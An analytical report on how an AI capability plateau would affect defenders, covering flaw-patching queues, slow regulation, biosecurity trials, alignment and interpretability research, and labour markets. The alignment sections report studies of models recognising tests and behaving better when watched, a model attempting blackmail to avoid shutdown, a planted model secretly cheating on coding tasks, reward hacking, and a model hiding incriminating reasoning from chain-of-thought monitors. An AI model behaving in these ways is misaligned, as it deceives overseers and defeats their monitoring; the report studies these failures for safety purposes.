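A flaw usually becomes more dangerous the longer it stays open, because one attacker's success attracts others. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to a model of a repair queue. New flaws appear at rate n, defenders discover each one at rate d, and they can patch discovered flaws at rate R. Because new flaws keep joining the queue, the effective patching rate is R − n. The number of attackers using an open flaw grows at rate a, which is the rate at which they attract others minus the rate at which they leave.

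The expected number of exploits per flaw (successful attacks, in this model) is finite only if

a < d and a < R − n

Defenders must therefore both discover flaws and remove them faster than attackers multiply. Being very fast at one does not make up for being too slow at the other.

In the paper's example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and the effective patching rate is 0.20. Each flaw is then exploited 34 times on average. If AI doubles the speed at which attackers attract others, and also doubles discovery and patching, effective patching rises to 1.20 because the number of new flaws stays the same. But attacker growth rises to 0.55, because attackers leave no sooner than before, while discovery rises only to 0.50, so the expected number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite.

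The average is infinite because of a few flaws that defenders overlook for a long time. The share of flaws still undiscovered after time t falls as e^(−0.5t), while the number of attackers on each grows as e^(0.55t). The growth outpaces the decline, so the longest-lived flaws push the average up without limit. Cosandal and colleagues also tried a version in which attackers gradually lose interest, and the total stayed finite. The infinite result isn't realistic, since real attackers would run out of victims, but it suggests that most of the harm may come from the flaws that stay open longest.

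The paper's example also holds the number of new flaws constant. If AI doubled that number too, because developers wrote more code, effective patching would be only 0.40, and defenders would be too slow at both tasks.

Nobody has measured the attacker growth rate, though it can evidently be high. Cosandal and colleagues cite an attack that exploited newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into the first system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

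If the sum of the discovery and patching rates is fixed, the best split in the model makes d equal to R − n. The open-source projects in Glasswing, which patch three or four flaws a day while reports pile up, would do better to put more effort into patching. An obscure program that nobody has searched for flaws would benefit more from discovery. This result assumes that a unit of discovery costs as much as a unit of patching, which is unlikely now that AI finds flaws so cheaply. The model also leaves out the time people take to install a patch.

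### A queue worked by hand

Suppose a new model finds 100 real flaws a month in a project for six months. By then it has found all the old flaws it can, and afterwards it finds only the 20 a month that new code introduces. The maintainers can fix 60 a month.

For the first six months the backlog grows by 100 − 60 = 40 flaws a month, so it reaches 240. It then shrinks by 60 − 20 = 40 a month and takes another six months to clear. More generally:

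months to clear = backlog ÷ (repair capacity − new findings per month)

The next table repeats the calculation for other repair capacities.

| Flaws fixed per month | Backlog after six months | Further months to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 2 |
| 60 | 240 | 6 |
| 40 | 360 | 18 |
| 30 | 420 | 42 |
| 20 | 480 | Never |

Halving the maintainers' capacity from 60 fixes a month to 30 makes the wait seven times as long, because the backlog is larger and they have much less time left after fixing new flaws. With a capacity of 60, a plateau that lasted a year from the model's arrival would be just long enough to clear the backlog. If a better model arrived after six months instead, and again produced 100 findings a month, the backlog would reach 480 by the end of the year.

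Safer new code helps almost as much as extra staff. With a capacity of 30 flaws a month, cutting new flaws from 20 to 10 a month after the surge would halve the wait to 21 months.

Mozilla's data can replace some of these assumptions. Its measured repair rate was 423 flaws in April, but over 100 people contributed code and many worked long days, so the autumn rate of at least 267 in four weeks may be easier to sustain. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), Grinstead counted fewer than 15 false positives. That means about 95 percent or more of Mozilla's AI findings were genuine, compared with closer to a quarter at curl.

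The 20 new flaws a month in the example are close to the 21.5 a month that Mozilla fixed in 2025, but programmers may have added flaws much faster than Mozilla fixed them. The length of the surge is also a guess, because it depends on how many flaws the model can find in the old code.

Researchers could estimate the total number of flaws in a program by running two models on the same old version of it. Suppose each model found 100 flaws, and 50 of those were found by both. The second model would have found half of the first model's flaws. If it also found about half of all the flaws, the total would be about 200. The true total would probably be higher, because both models would tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones.

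## How long public institutions and physical defences take to adapt

A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but governments often need years to write a rule and start enforcing it, and factories have to make a vaccine dose by dose. A plateau could especially help these slower defences if institutions used the time.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of limiting harm from AI. Developers and governments can change what AI systems can do or who has access to them, or society can adapt, which means reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has already spread to a given extent. During a plateau, the best models would stop improving but could keep spreading.

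Suppose a criminal uses a model to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to particular employees. He wants to break into an arms manufacturer's computers and sell what he finds to a foreign government. Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible responses by when they take effect:

- Avoidance makes the attack less likely. The manufacturer can keep its employees' contact details private, and governments can make punishment a credible threat.
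- Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can train staff to recognise such emails, or require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- Remedy reduces the damage after a break-in. For example, the manufacturer can plant false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what he has bought.

To adapt, a society has to notice and assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it works. A manufacturer might notice from incident reports that fraudulent emails have become more convincing, choose staff training because it is cheap, and train everyone. It could then find that training was a poor choice. In "Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice" (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. The trained employees'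 failure rate was less than two percentage points below that of untrained ones. A manufacturer with the same result should choose a different response, probably restricting access to its files.

Ho's trial lasted eight months. At the current pace, the best models gain about nine ECI points in that time, enough to nearly quadruple the length of the tasks they can handle. If AI capability plateaued, the result of such a trial would stay relevant for longer, though criminals could still learn to write better emails with the same model.

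### From a recognised problem to a working rule

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission consulted the public on a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the law on 21 April 2021, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The Act came into force in August 2024, and most of the high-risk duties were due to apply two years later.

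Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delays at 16 and 12 months respectively. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU postponed them mainly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise them.

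Illinois moved faster. On 6 July 2026 it became the third American state, after California and New York, to regulate frontier developers, and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That was five months after a forerunner of the bill, with the same name, appeared on 3 February (FastDemocracy, *AI Safety Measures Act*, 2026). February is a fairer starting point than January 2025, when the bill got its number, because the bill was about predatory loans until senators replaced its entire text in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The audits begin in January 2028.

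The table shows the number of months from each starting point to a working rule. The progress figures are illustrative calculations from ECI scores. The figures for the EU duties cover only the period from the first GPT-4 to November 2026, and the Illinois figure is based on an assumed 14 points a year.

| Rule | Counted from | Applies from | Months | Frontier progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
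| EU duties, stand-alone systems | White paper, February 2020 | December 2027 | 94 | More than 48 points |
| EU duties, AI in products | White paper, February 2020 | August 2028 | 102 | More than 48 points |
| Illinois audits | Forerunner bill, February 2026 | January 2028 | 23 | About 27 points |
| EU ban on AI-generated nude images of real people | Proposal to amend the AI Act, November 2025 | December 2026 | 13 | About 21 points |
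| EU postponement of the high-risk duties | Proposal to amend the AI Act, November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 | About 9 points |

How long adaptation appears to take depends heavily on the starting point. Illinois could borrow from earlier bills, including a Californian one from February 2024 that would have required annual audits from 2026 if the governor had not vetoed it. Counted from that bill, audits will have taken 47 months. The ban on nude images also took longer than it appears, since Bernardi and colleagues were already citing such images in 2024 as a harm that open-weight models had caused. Still, the EU could add a ban to an existing law fairly quickly, partly because it didn't have to wait for detailed technical standards. The postponement took only eight months from the Commission's proposal, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 19 November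 2025.

If progress continues at its recent pace, the first Illinois auditors will face models further ahead of those from February 2026 than GPT-5 was of the first GPT-4. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* may still work reasonably well, because it lets developers define dangerous capabilities in their own safety frameworks and requires them to review those frameworks every year. But its scope could become outdated, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers will be able to build equally capable models with less computing power as training methods improve.

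A rule can also disappear before it takes effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a weaker one based on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a bill in Congress would bar states from imposing new audit requirements on AI developers, although one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a clause that would override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

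Governments can move faster when they don't impose binding rules. The US government launched Gold Eagle, its system for coordinating reports of software flaws, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In September the White House got six technology companies to sign an accord that includes outside audits, but CBS News describes the accord as voluntary and nonbinding. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in November.

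### Testers who cannot keep up

Regulators need people who can find out what a model does. In July 2026, some independent testers said that developers were giving them days rather than weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often share a single capped connection, so they run out of capacity before finishing a large test.

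Good tests are also expensive. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity test in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing.

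A plateau would relieve some of this pressure. With fewer new models, testers could study each one for longer, and an expensive test would stay useful for more than a few months. They could also work on a harder problem that Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, described to Axios: models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently elsewhere.

But testers would still need the developers' permission. Chan said companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them, and he attributed the short deadlines and limited access to that dependence. The Illinois law removes this dependence only for auditors. Developers must show them all the materials they reasonably need, but the auditors' job is to check compliance with the law, including whether a developer follows its own framework. A large developer must publish how much outsiders were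 involved in tests before release, but it could apparently comply by reporting that they were hardly involved. Auditors also need people with technical expertise in frontier safety, so they may hire from the same small group as the testers.

### Biological defences

How urgently biological defences are needed depends partly on how much AI helps people without laboratory experience. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial of 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block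 dangerous biological requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

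The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. So few participants finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Using AI more did not predict better results at growing cells, but participants had only four hours of training with it, and more skilled users might gain more.

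The models in the trial are also old. The best ones available when it began scored about 147 on the ECI, 27 points below the record in November 2026. The best score had already risen by about eight points when the results appeared in February 2026. General scores don't measure how much a model helps in a laboratory, so they can't be used to predict the result of a repeat trial. During a plateau, researchers could at least publish results on the best models before those models were out of date.

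Screening DNA orders is, in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, an avoidance measure. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The American government published voluntary guidance in 2010. A stricter 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, more than 15 years after the first guidance, screening in the United States was still largely voluntary. The European Commission did not propose compulsory rules until December 2025.

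Screening software can improve much faster than the law. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening programs missed many of them. The programs' developers wrote patches that raised detection to about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work, though the patches help only at companies that screen.

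Physical defences against a pandemic, such as vaccines and masks, depend heavily on factories. Regulators authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. But a year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Better AI might shorten the design stage, but that was already the quickest part. During a plateau, governments could build factories and stockpile masks without better AI models. A good mask would also still work after a jump in AI capability, unlike many software safeguards, because it filters a virus whether or not AI helped to create that virus.

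### Time to act and reasons to act

If AI capability plateaued, new models would be less likely to delay legislation. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and European lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they were already debating. But the EU gave mostly administrative reasons for its 2026 postponement, and national authorities would still need staff during a plateau.

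The history of smoking suggests that institutions can adapt slowly even when a technology is stable. In 1950, British researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, but England did not ban smoking in enclosed public places until 2007. Cigarettes changed far less over those decades than AI does in two years. Tobacco companies fought the rules, and AI companies whose growth is falling might also fight costly ones.

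Attention may also fade if nothing alarming happens. Justin Gallagher's "Learning about an Infrequent Event" (2014) found that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9 percent after a flood, then gradually fell to its old level within about a decade, even though the risk of flooding hadn't changed. Governments can behave the same way. The United States distributed about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. By March 2020 it had about 12 million unexpired masks.

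Voters give governments little reason to prepare for disasters. In "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party at elections for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though, by Healy and Malhotra's estimate, a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage.

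More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Part of that concern would probably survive a plateau, because people would still live near data centres and criminals would still misuse existing models. Worry about what the next model might do seems more likely to fade, along with support for the defences that would be needed if capabilities later jumped.

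Rules that are already law depend less on continued attention. If a plateau began in January 2027 and lasted two years, both sets of EU duties and the Illinois audits would take effect before it ended, and Illinois's first public report on safety incidents would be due by 1 January 2029. If the plateau lasted only one year, only the EU's duties for stand-alone systems would take effect during it, less than a month before it ended. A new law that took as long as the Illinois audits to go from introduction to taking effect would only just fit into a two-year plateau if legislators introduced it at the start.

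Legislators could still postpone these dates, and would find it easier once voters had stopped worrying. Anthony Downs observed in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) that agencies and programmes created while public concern is high usually outlast it. Governments that want to use a plateau would therefore do best to set the deadlines and fund the inspectors before it begins, or very early on.

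## Whether alignment and interpretability research can catch up

Auditors checking whether an AI model is safe need tests that the model can't recognise as tests, and these are getting harder to write. Alignment researchers try to make models behave as intended. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from the numbers inside it, so that people don't have to judge it by its answers alone. Developers keep replacing the models that both groups study, and a plateau could let researchers finish studying one model before the next appears.

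### What catching up would mean

Before releasing each model, a developer's safety researchers could write down how they expect it to misbehave in use and how often, then compare those predictions with what happened after some months of use. If they were roughly right about several models in a row, and no serious failure had surprised them, it would be fair to say they had caught up.

Ordinary testing can't rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, researchers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in less than about 3/n of cases. After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures a day for a model that performs a million tasks a day. This bound holds only if the model behaves in use as it does in tests.

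That assumption failed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team recounts in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers found and subtracted the internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. This was part of the pre-release audit, so interpretability was already useful in practice. But the 8 percent figure does not predict how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because alignment tests often put a model in unusually tempting situations.

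Researchers can also test their tools on deliberately planted faults. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Amodei, describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Such tests let researchers check their findings against a known answer, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

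### Work that starts again with each model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words a model is disposed to say at some point, even if it never says them. It takes less compute than many other interpretability methods.

A language model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's internal state at that token is a long list of numbers, h. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix, W, to get a score for every token that could come next. Multiplying a middle layer's list by W gives less reliable results, and mostly nonsense in the early layers, because the model has not yet put its numbers into their final form. The lens corrects for this as follows:

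1. Run the model on a prompt and calculate how a small change in h at a middle layer would change the last layer's numbers, at that token and all later ones. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
2. Do this for 1,000 varied prompts and average the results, which gives one matrix, J, for each layer. The averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt.
3. To read the model's state on a new text, calculate W × norm(J × h), where norm rescales the numbers, and sort the tokens by score.
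4. Change the pattern for one of the top words and see whether the model's answer changes.

Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens partway through. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

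The first two steps have to be repeated for every new model, but a computer does them without further training. Reading a text then takes one multiplication per layer. People still have to decide where in a long transcript to look, interpret the words and design the experiments in step 4. Gurnee and colleagues warn that they can't make sense of some lists.

A feature dictionary takes more work. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each h as a combination of a few "features" from a list of millions, and then have to work out what each feature means. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Labelling them at one minute each would take a person about 250 working years, so researchers have AI do it. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the dictionary covered at most 3 percent of them. Circuit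 maps, which trace how features trigger one another, were further behind. In 2025 researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions.

A dictionary describes one model, so researchers generally have to make a new dictionary for a model trained from scratch, which arranges its numbers differently. They can reuse more of their work when a developer only trains an existing model further. In "SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models" (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues found that a dictionary made for a base model usually also worked on the chatbot built from it.

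Methods and code carry over to new models much better than dictionaries and circuit maps do. Anthropic published its code for the lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model. A plateau would therefore help most with dictionaries and circuit maps, which now go out of date before anyone finishes them.

### The publication lag

Nobody seems to have surveyed how long interpretability papers take to appear after the models they study, but three of Anthropic's papers give a rough idea. "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) presented the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly on Sonnet 4.5 and repeated some of their analyses on other models.

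| Paper | Model | Model released | Paper published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scaling Monosemanticity" | Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | May 2024 | 2.5 months |
| "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | July 2026 | 9 months |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | July 2026 | 7 months |
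| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 months |

Three papers from one company can't establish a trend, and the paper with the longest lag is also very long. The table also gives little indication of when Anthropic learned something, since its researchers can study a model before release. It better indicates when everyone else can start checking the results.

Between the release of Sonnet 4.5 and the publication of the paper on it, the best ECI score rose by about 12 points, which corresponds to tasks roughly five times as long, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If a plateau had begun when Sonnet 4.5 came out, the paper would have described a model still at the frontier. Other researchers would then have had three months to replicate the results before a better model appeared if the plateau lasted one year, or 15 months if it lasted two.

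### Amodei's race and a more modest aim

Amodei's 2025 essay described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted a check-up for AI models, like an MRI scan, that would probably reveal most serious problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expected it within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He argued that a lead of one or two years over China might determine whether the scan worked in time, because democracies could spend part of that lead on interpretability.

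Amodei's dates make this hard to believe. Five to ten years from April 2025 puts the scan between 2030 and 2035. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2027, a two-year delay moves it to 2029, still before the scan is ready. The delay would be decisive only if the scan came early or powerful AI came late. Amodei also had a nearer goal, for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he pointed out that every advance helps even if the scan is incomplete. A plateau of a year or two would more plausibly allow gains like these than a finished scan.

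Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been pursuing something like the scan but largely gave it up in late 2025. It moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems where researchers can measure whether they have succeeded. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now wanted to test its work on today's models. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

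The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reproduced a model's internal numbers, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful. The team learned more when it tried practical tasks, though the results were often disappointing. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

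One reader of the team's post objected that people who make important discoveries can rarely say in advance what they will be good for, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The team does not rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment. A long plateau would strengthen the case for trying, because researchers could pursue projects that need years to produce results. But if complete understanding is out of reach for technical reasons, extra time won't provide it, and the modest approach is useful even if no plateau comes.

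Some people doubt that anyone needs to see inside models. VentureBeat reported that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, replying to Amodei, said people judge most technologies by how reliably they work under real conditions rather than by full transparency. This is true of aircraft engines, but an engine can't recognise a test and change how it runs. For models that recognise tests, looking inside may be the only way to find out whether good results reflect how they behave in real use.

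### What the lens found

Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, "leverage" and part of "blackmail" appeared in the lens, along with "fake" and "fictional".

The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate should be below 1.7 percent. The researchers then removed the patterns for 28 tokens connected with testing, such as "fake" and "simulation", and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 percent. In the other 93 percent it behaved well, usually because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong. Removing so many patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways, so 7 percent is only a rough estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail if it believed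 the situation was real.

The lens also picked up signs of a planted fault. Anthropic's researchers tested it on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Further safety training had made the model look well behaved in conversation, but not in longer coding work. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fraud" and "secretly" still appeared in the lens as the model began to answer. However, the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model when they counted words related to deception, and someone auditing a new model wouldn't know which words to count.

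Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring. It only finds concepts that have a single-token name, and a model may carry out a well-practised bad habit without the relevant words appearing. Still, the results led to a way of changing behaviour. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody interrupted it during the test. When they removed the patterns the training added, the score rose back to 0.22. This is good evidence that they understood why the training worked, at least in this case.

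### Automated alignment researchers

Both fields are short of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment had far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. They built AI agents that outperformed people on one open problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each failure, five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying each one for about half an hour on a single chip and sharing their scores. The agents could not copy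 answers from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it made the target model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures. The best method closed 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score on reward hacking and 82 percent on deception, but only 26 percent on sycophancy. The average was 59 percent. The improvements also appeared on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, some of them from a different developer. Researchers had to run each method again on the larger model but didn't have to invent a new one, so this kind of alignment work does seem to transfer. Most of the models were small, though, with two to seven billion parameters.

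Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures that people worked on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. The researchers never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck would explain part of its score. The costs may matter more than the ranking, because an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. At that price, a laboratory can afford to let agents try many ideas that fail.

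In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. The true difference could be larger, because the early version had already received some alignment training and Sonnet 5 was optimising the same automated audit that produced the scores. The two models were also only two ECI points apart, while a full catch-up jump after a one-year plateau would be about 14 points. The experiment provides little evidence on whether the same methods would work across a gap of that size.

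The agents need a benchmark to improve on, and none exists for a failure that first appears in a new model. Serious failures may also show up only in work that lasts for days. If each attempt took three days rather than half an hour, five agents would need three months to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A plateau would help, because the models studied in slow experiments would still be the best available when the experiments ended.

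### Astra's reasoning

Developers have relied on reading a reasoning model's chain of thought, the written steps of its reasoning, as an easier alternative to interpretability. This method became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company calling the change "a substantial decrease".

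Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. By other measures, Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Some of that drop could be because its reasoning was harder to read, if the monitors relied on that reasoning. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought, and the Jacobian lens is one candidate.

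The design of future models could make this research harder. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, so longer reasoning requires it to generate intermediate text and process that text as input. A looped model can do more of its reasoning before it generates any text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the prospect of other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

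### Safety work during the 2026 pauses

The pauses of 2026 mostly produced better containment, such as OpenAI's isolation of its research systems. By the time OpenAI released Astra in September, it was also encrypting saved copies of its models and requiring an alignment evaluation before staff could use a model internally. Anthropic's longer pretraining delay has also had its clearest results so far in security rather than alignment.

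This work is valuable, and much of it should carry over to new models, since isolation doesn't depend on how a model represents a concept such as "spider". But it limits the damage from a misaligned model without making the model better aligned. No major interpretability result seems to have come out of a pause, which is unsurprising because pauses last weeks and papers take months. Automated research could change this, since Chen and colleagues' agents finished each search in two days. Even an 11-day pause is long enough for several searches if the developer gives the agents some of its idle chips.

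### Whether a stable model would help

A plateau would give safety researchers more time, but it would also slow their work, because better models speed it up. Suppose, for illustration, that better models double the speed of safety research every year and that dangerous capability is two years away. With steady progress, researchers would do as much work before the danger arrives as they could do in 4.3 years at today's speed. If frontier models stopped improving for a year and then resumed their old pace, researchers would gain an extra year at today's speed, and the total would rise to 5.3 years.

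If the frontier instead caught up fully after the one-year stop, the danger would arrive on its original date. Researchers would have spent the first year with models that didn't improve, and the total would fall to 3.9. To make up the difference, they would have to get 44 percent more done during the plateau than they would at today's speed.

A gain of that size seems possible in interpretability, because with a stable model researchers would not have to remake their dictionaries and outsiders would have time to check results. It is less likely for the automated agents, which already finish their experiments long before the next model arrives and would benefit more from being smarter than from having more time.

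Some failures also can't be studied until a model is capable enough to have them. Earlier Claude models sometimes attempted blackmail in the staged scenario, so the test worked on them. If progress had stopped with those models, researchers would have had less reason to learn how to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. A plateau that began now would give researchers a better start, because today's models already recognise tests and can partly control what their reasoning reveals. They could work on at least some of the right problems, though they still couldn't know what problems the next models would add.

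Model architectures could also change during a plateau in capability. Developers who could no longer compete on capability would probably compete on price, and looped designs are more efficient. Researchers might spend the plateau learning to interpret one architecture while companies switched to another that was just as capable but harder to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, has urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable. A plateau would give companies more time to agree on a standard, but price competition would also give each of them a stronger financial reason to break it.

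## How fast labour markets adjust

AI displaces workers when employers adopt it, which may be years after developers release the model. This adoption gap gives workers some protection, which would gradually disappear if firms caught up during a plateau. The harm would depend on how quickly firms cut jobs compared with how quickly workers could leave them.

### Shrinking an occupation without layoffs

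An employer that needs fewer people can stop hiring and wait for some of its staff to retire or resign. Workers can move to other jobs, retrain, or take up kinds of work that didn't exist before.

In "New Frontiers" (2024), David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of jobs that had not existed in 1940, a change that took 78 years. Retraining is faster. Benjamin Hyman's "Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?" (2018) followed Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Those who got into a federal programme that paid for retraining earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers who didn't, although by the end of the decade their yearly pay was no higher than the others'.

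Suppose, for illustration, that an occupation employs 1,000 people, that 5 percent of them leave each year anyway, and that AI eventually cuts demand for their work by 40 percent. If the fall takes ten years, demand drops by about 5 percent a year. Employers can manage this by not replacing the people who leave, and nobody loses a job. If it takes two years, demand drops by about 22.5 percent a year. Departures cover 5 points of that, so employers have to lay off roughly 17.5 percent of the workforce each year. In general:

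yearly layoffs = 1 − (1 − d)^(1/T) − a

Here d is the total fall in demand, T is the number of years the fall takes, and a is the share of workers who leave anyway.

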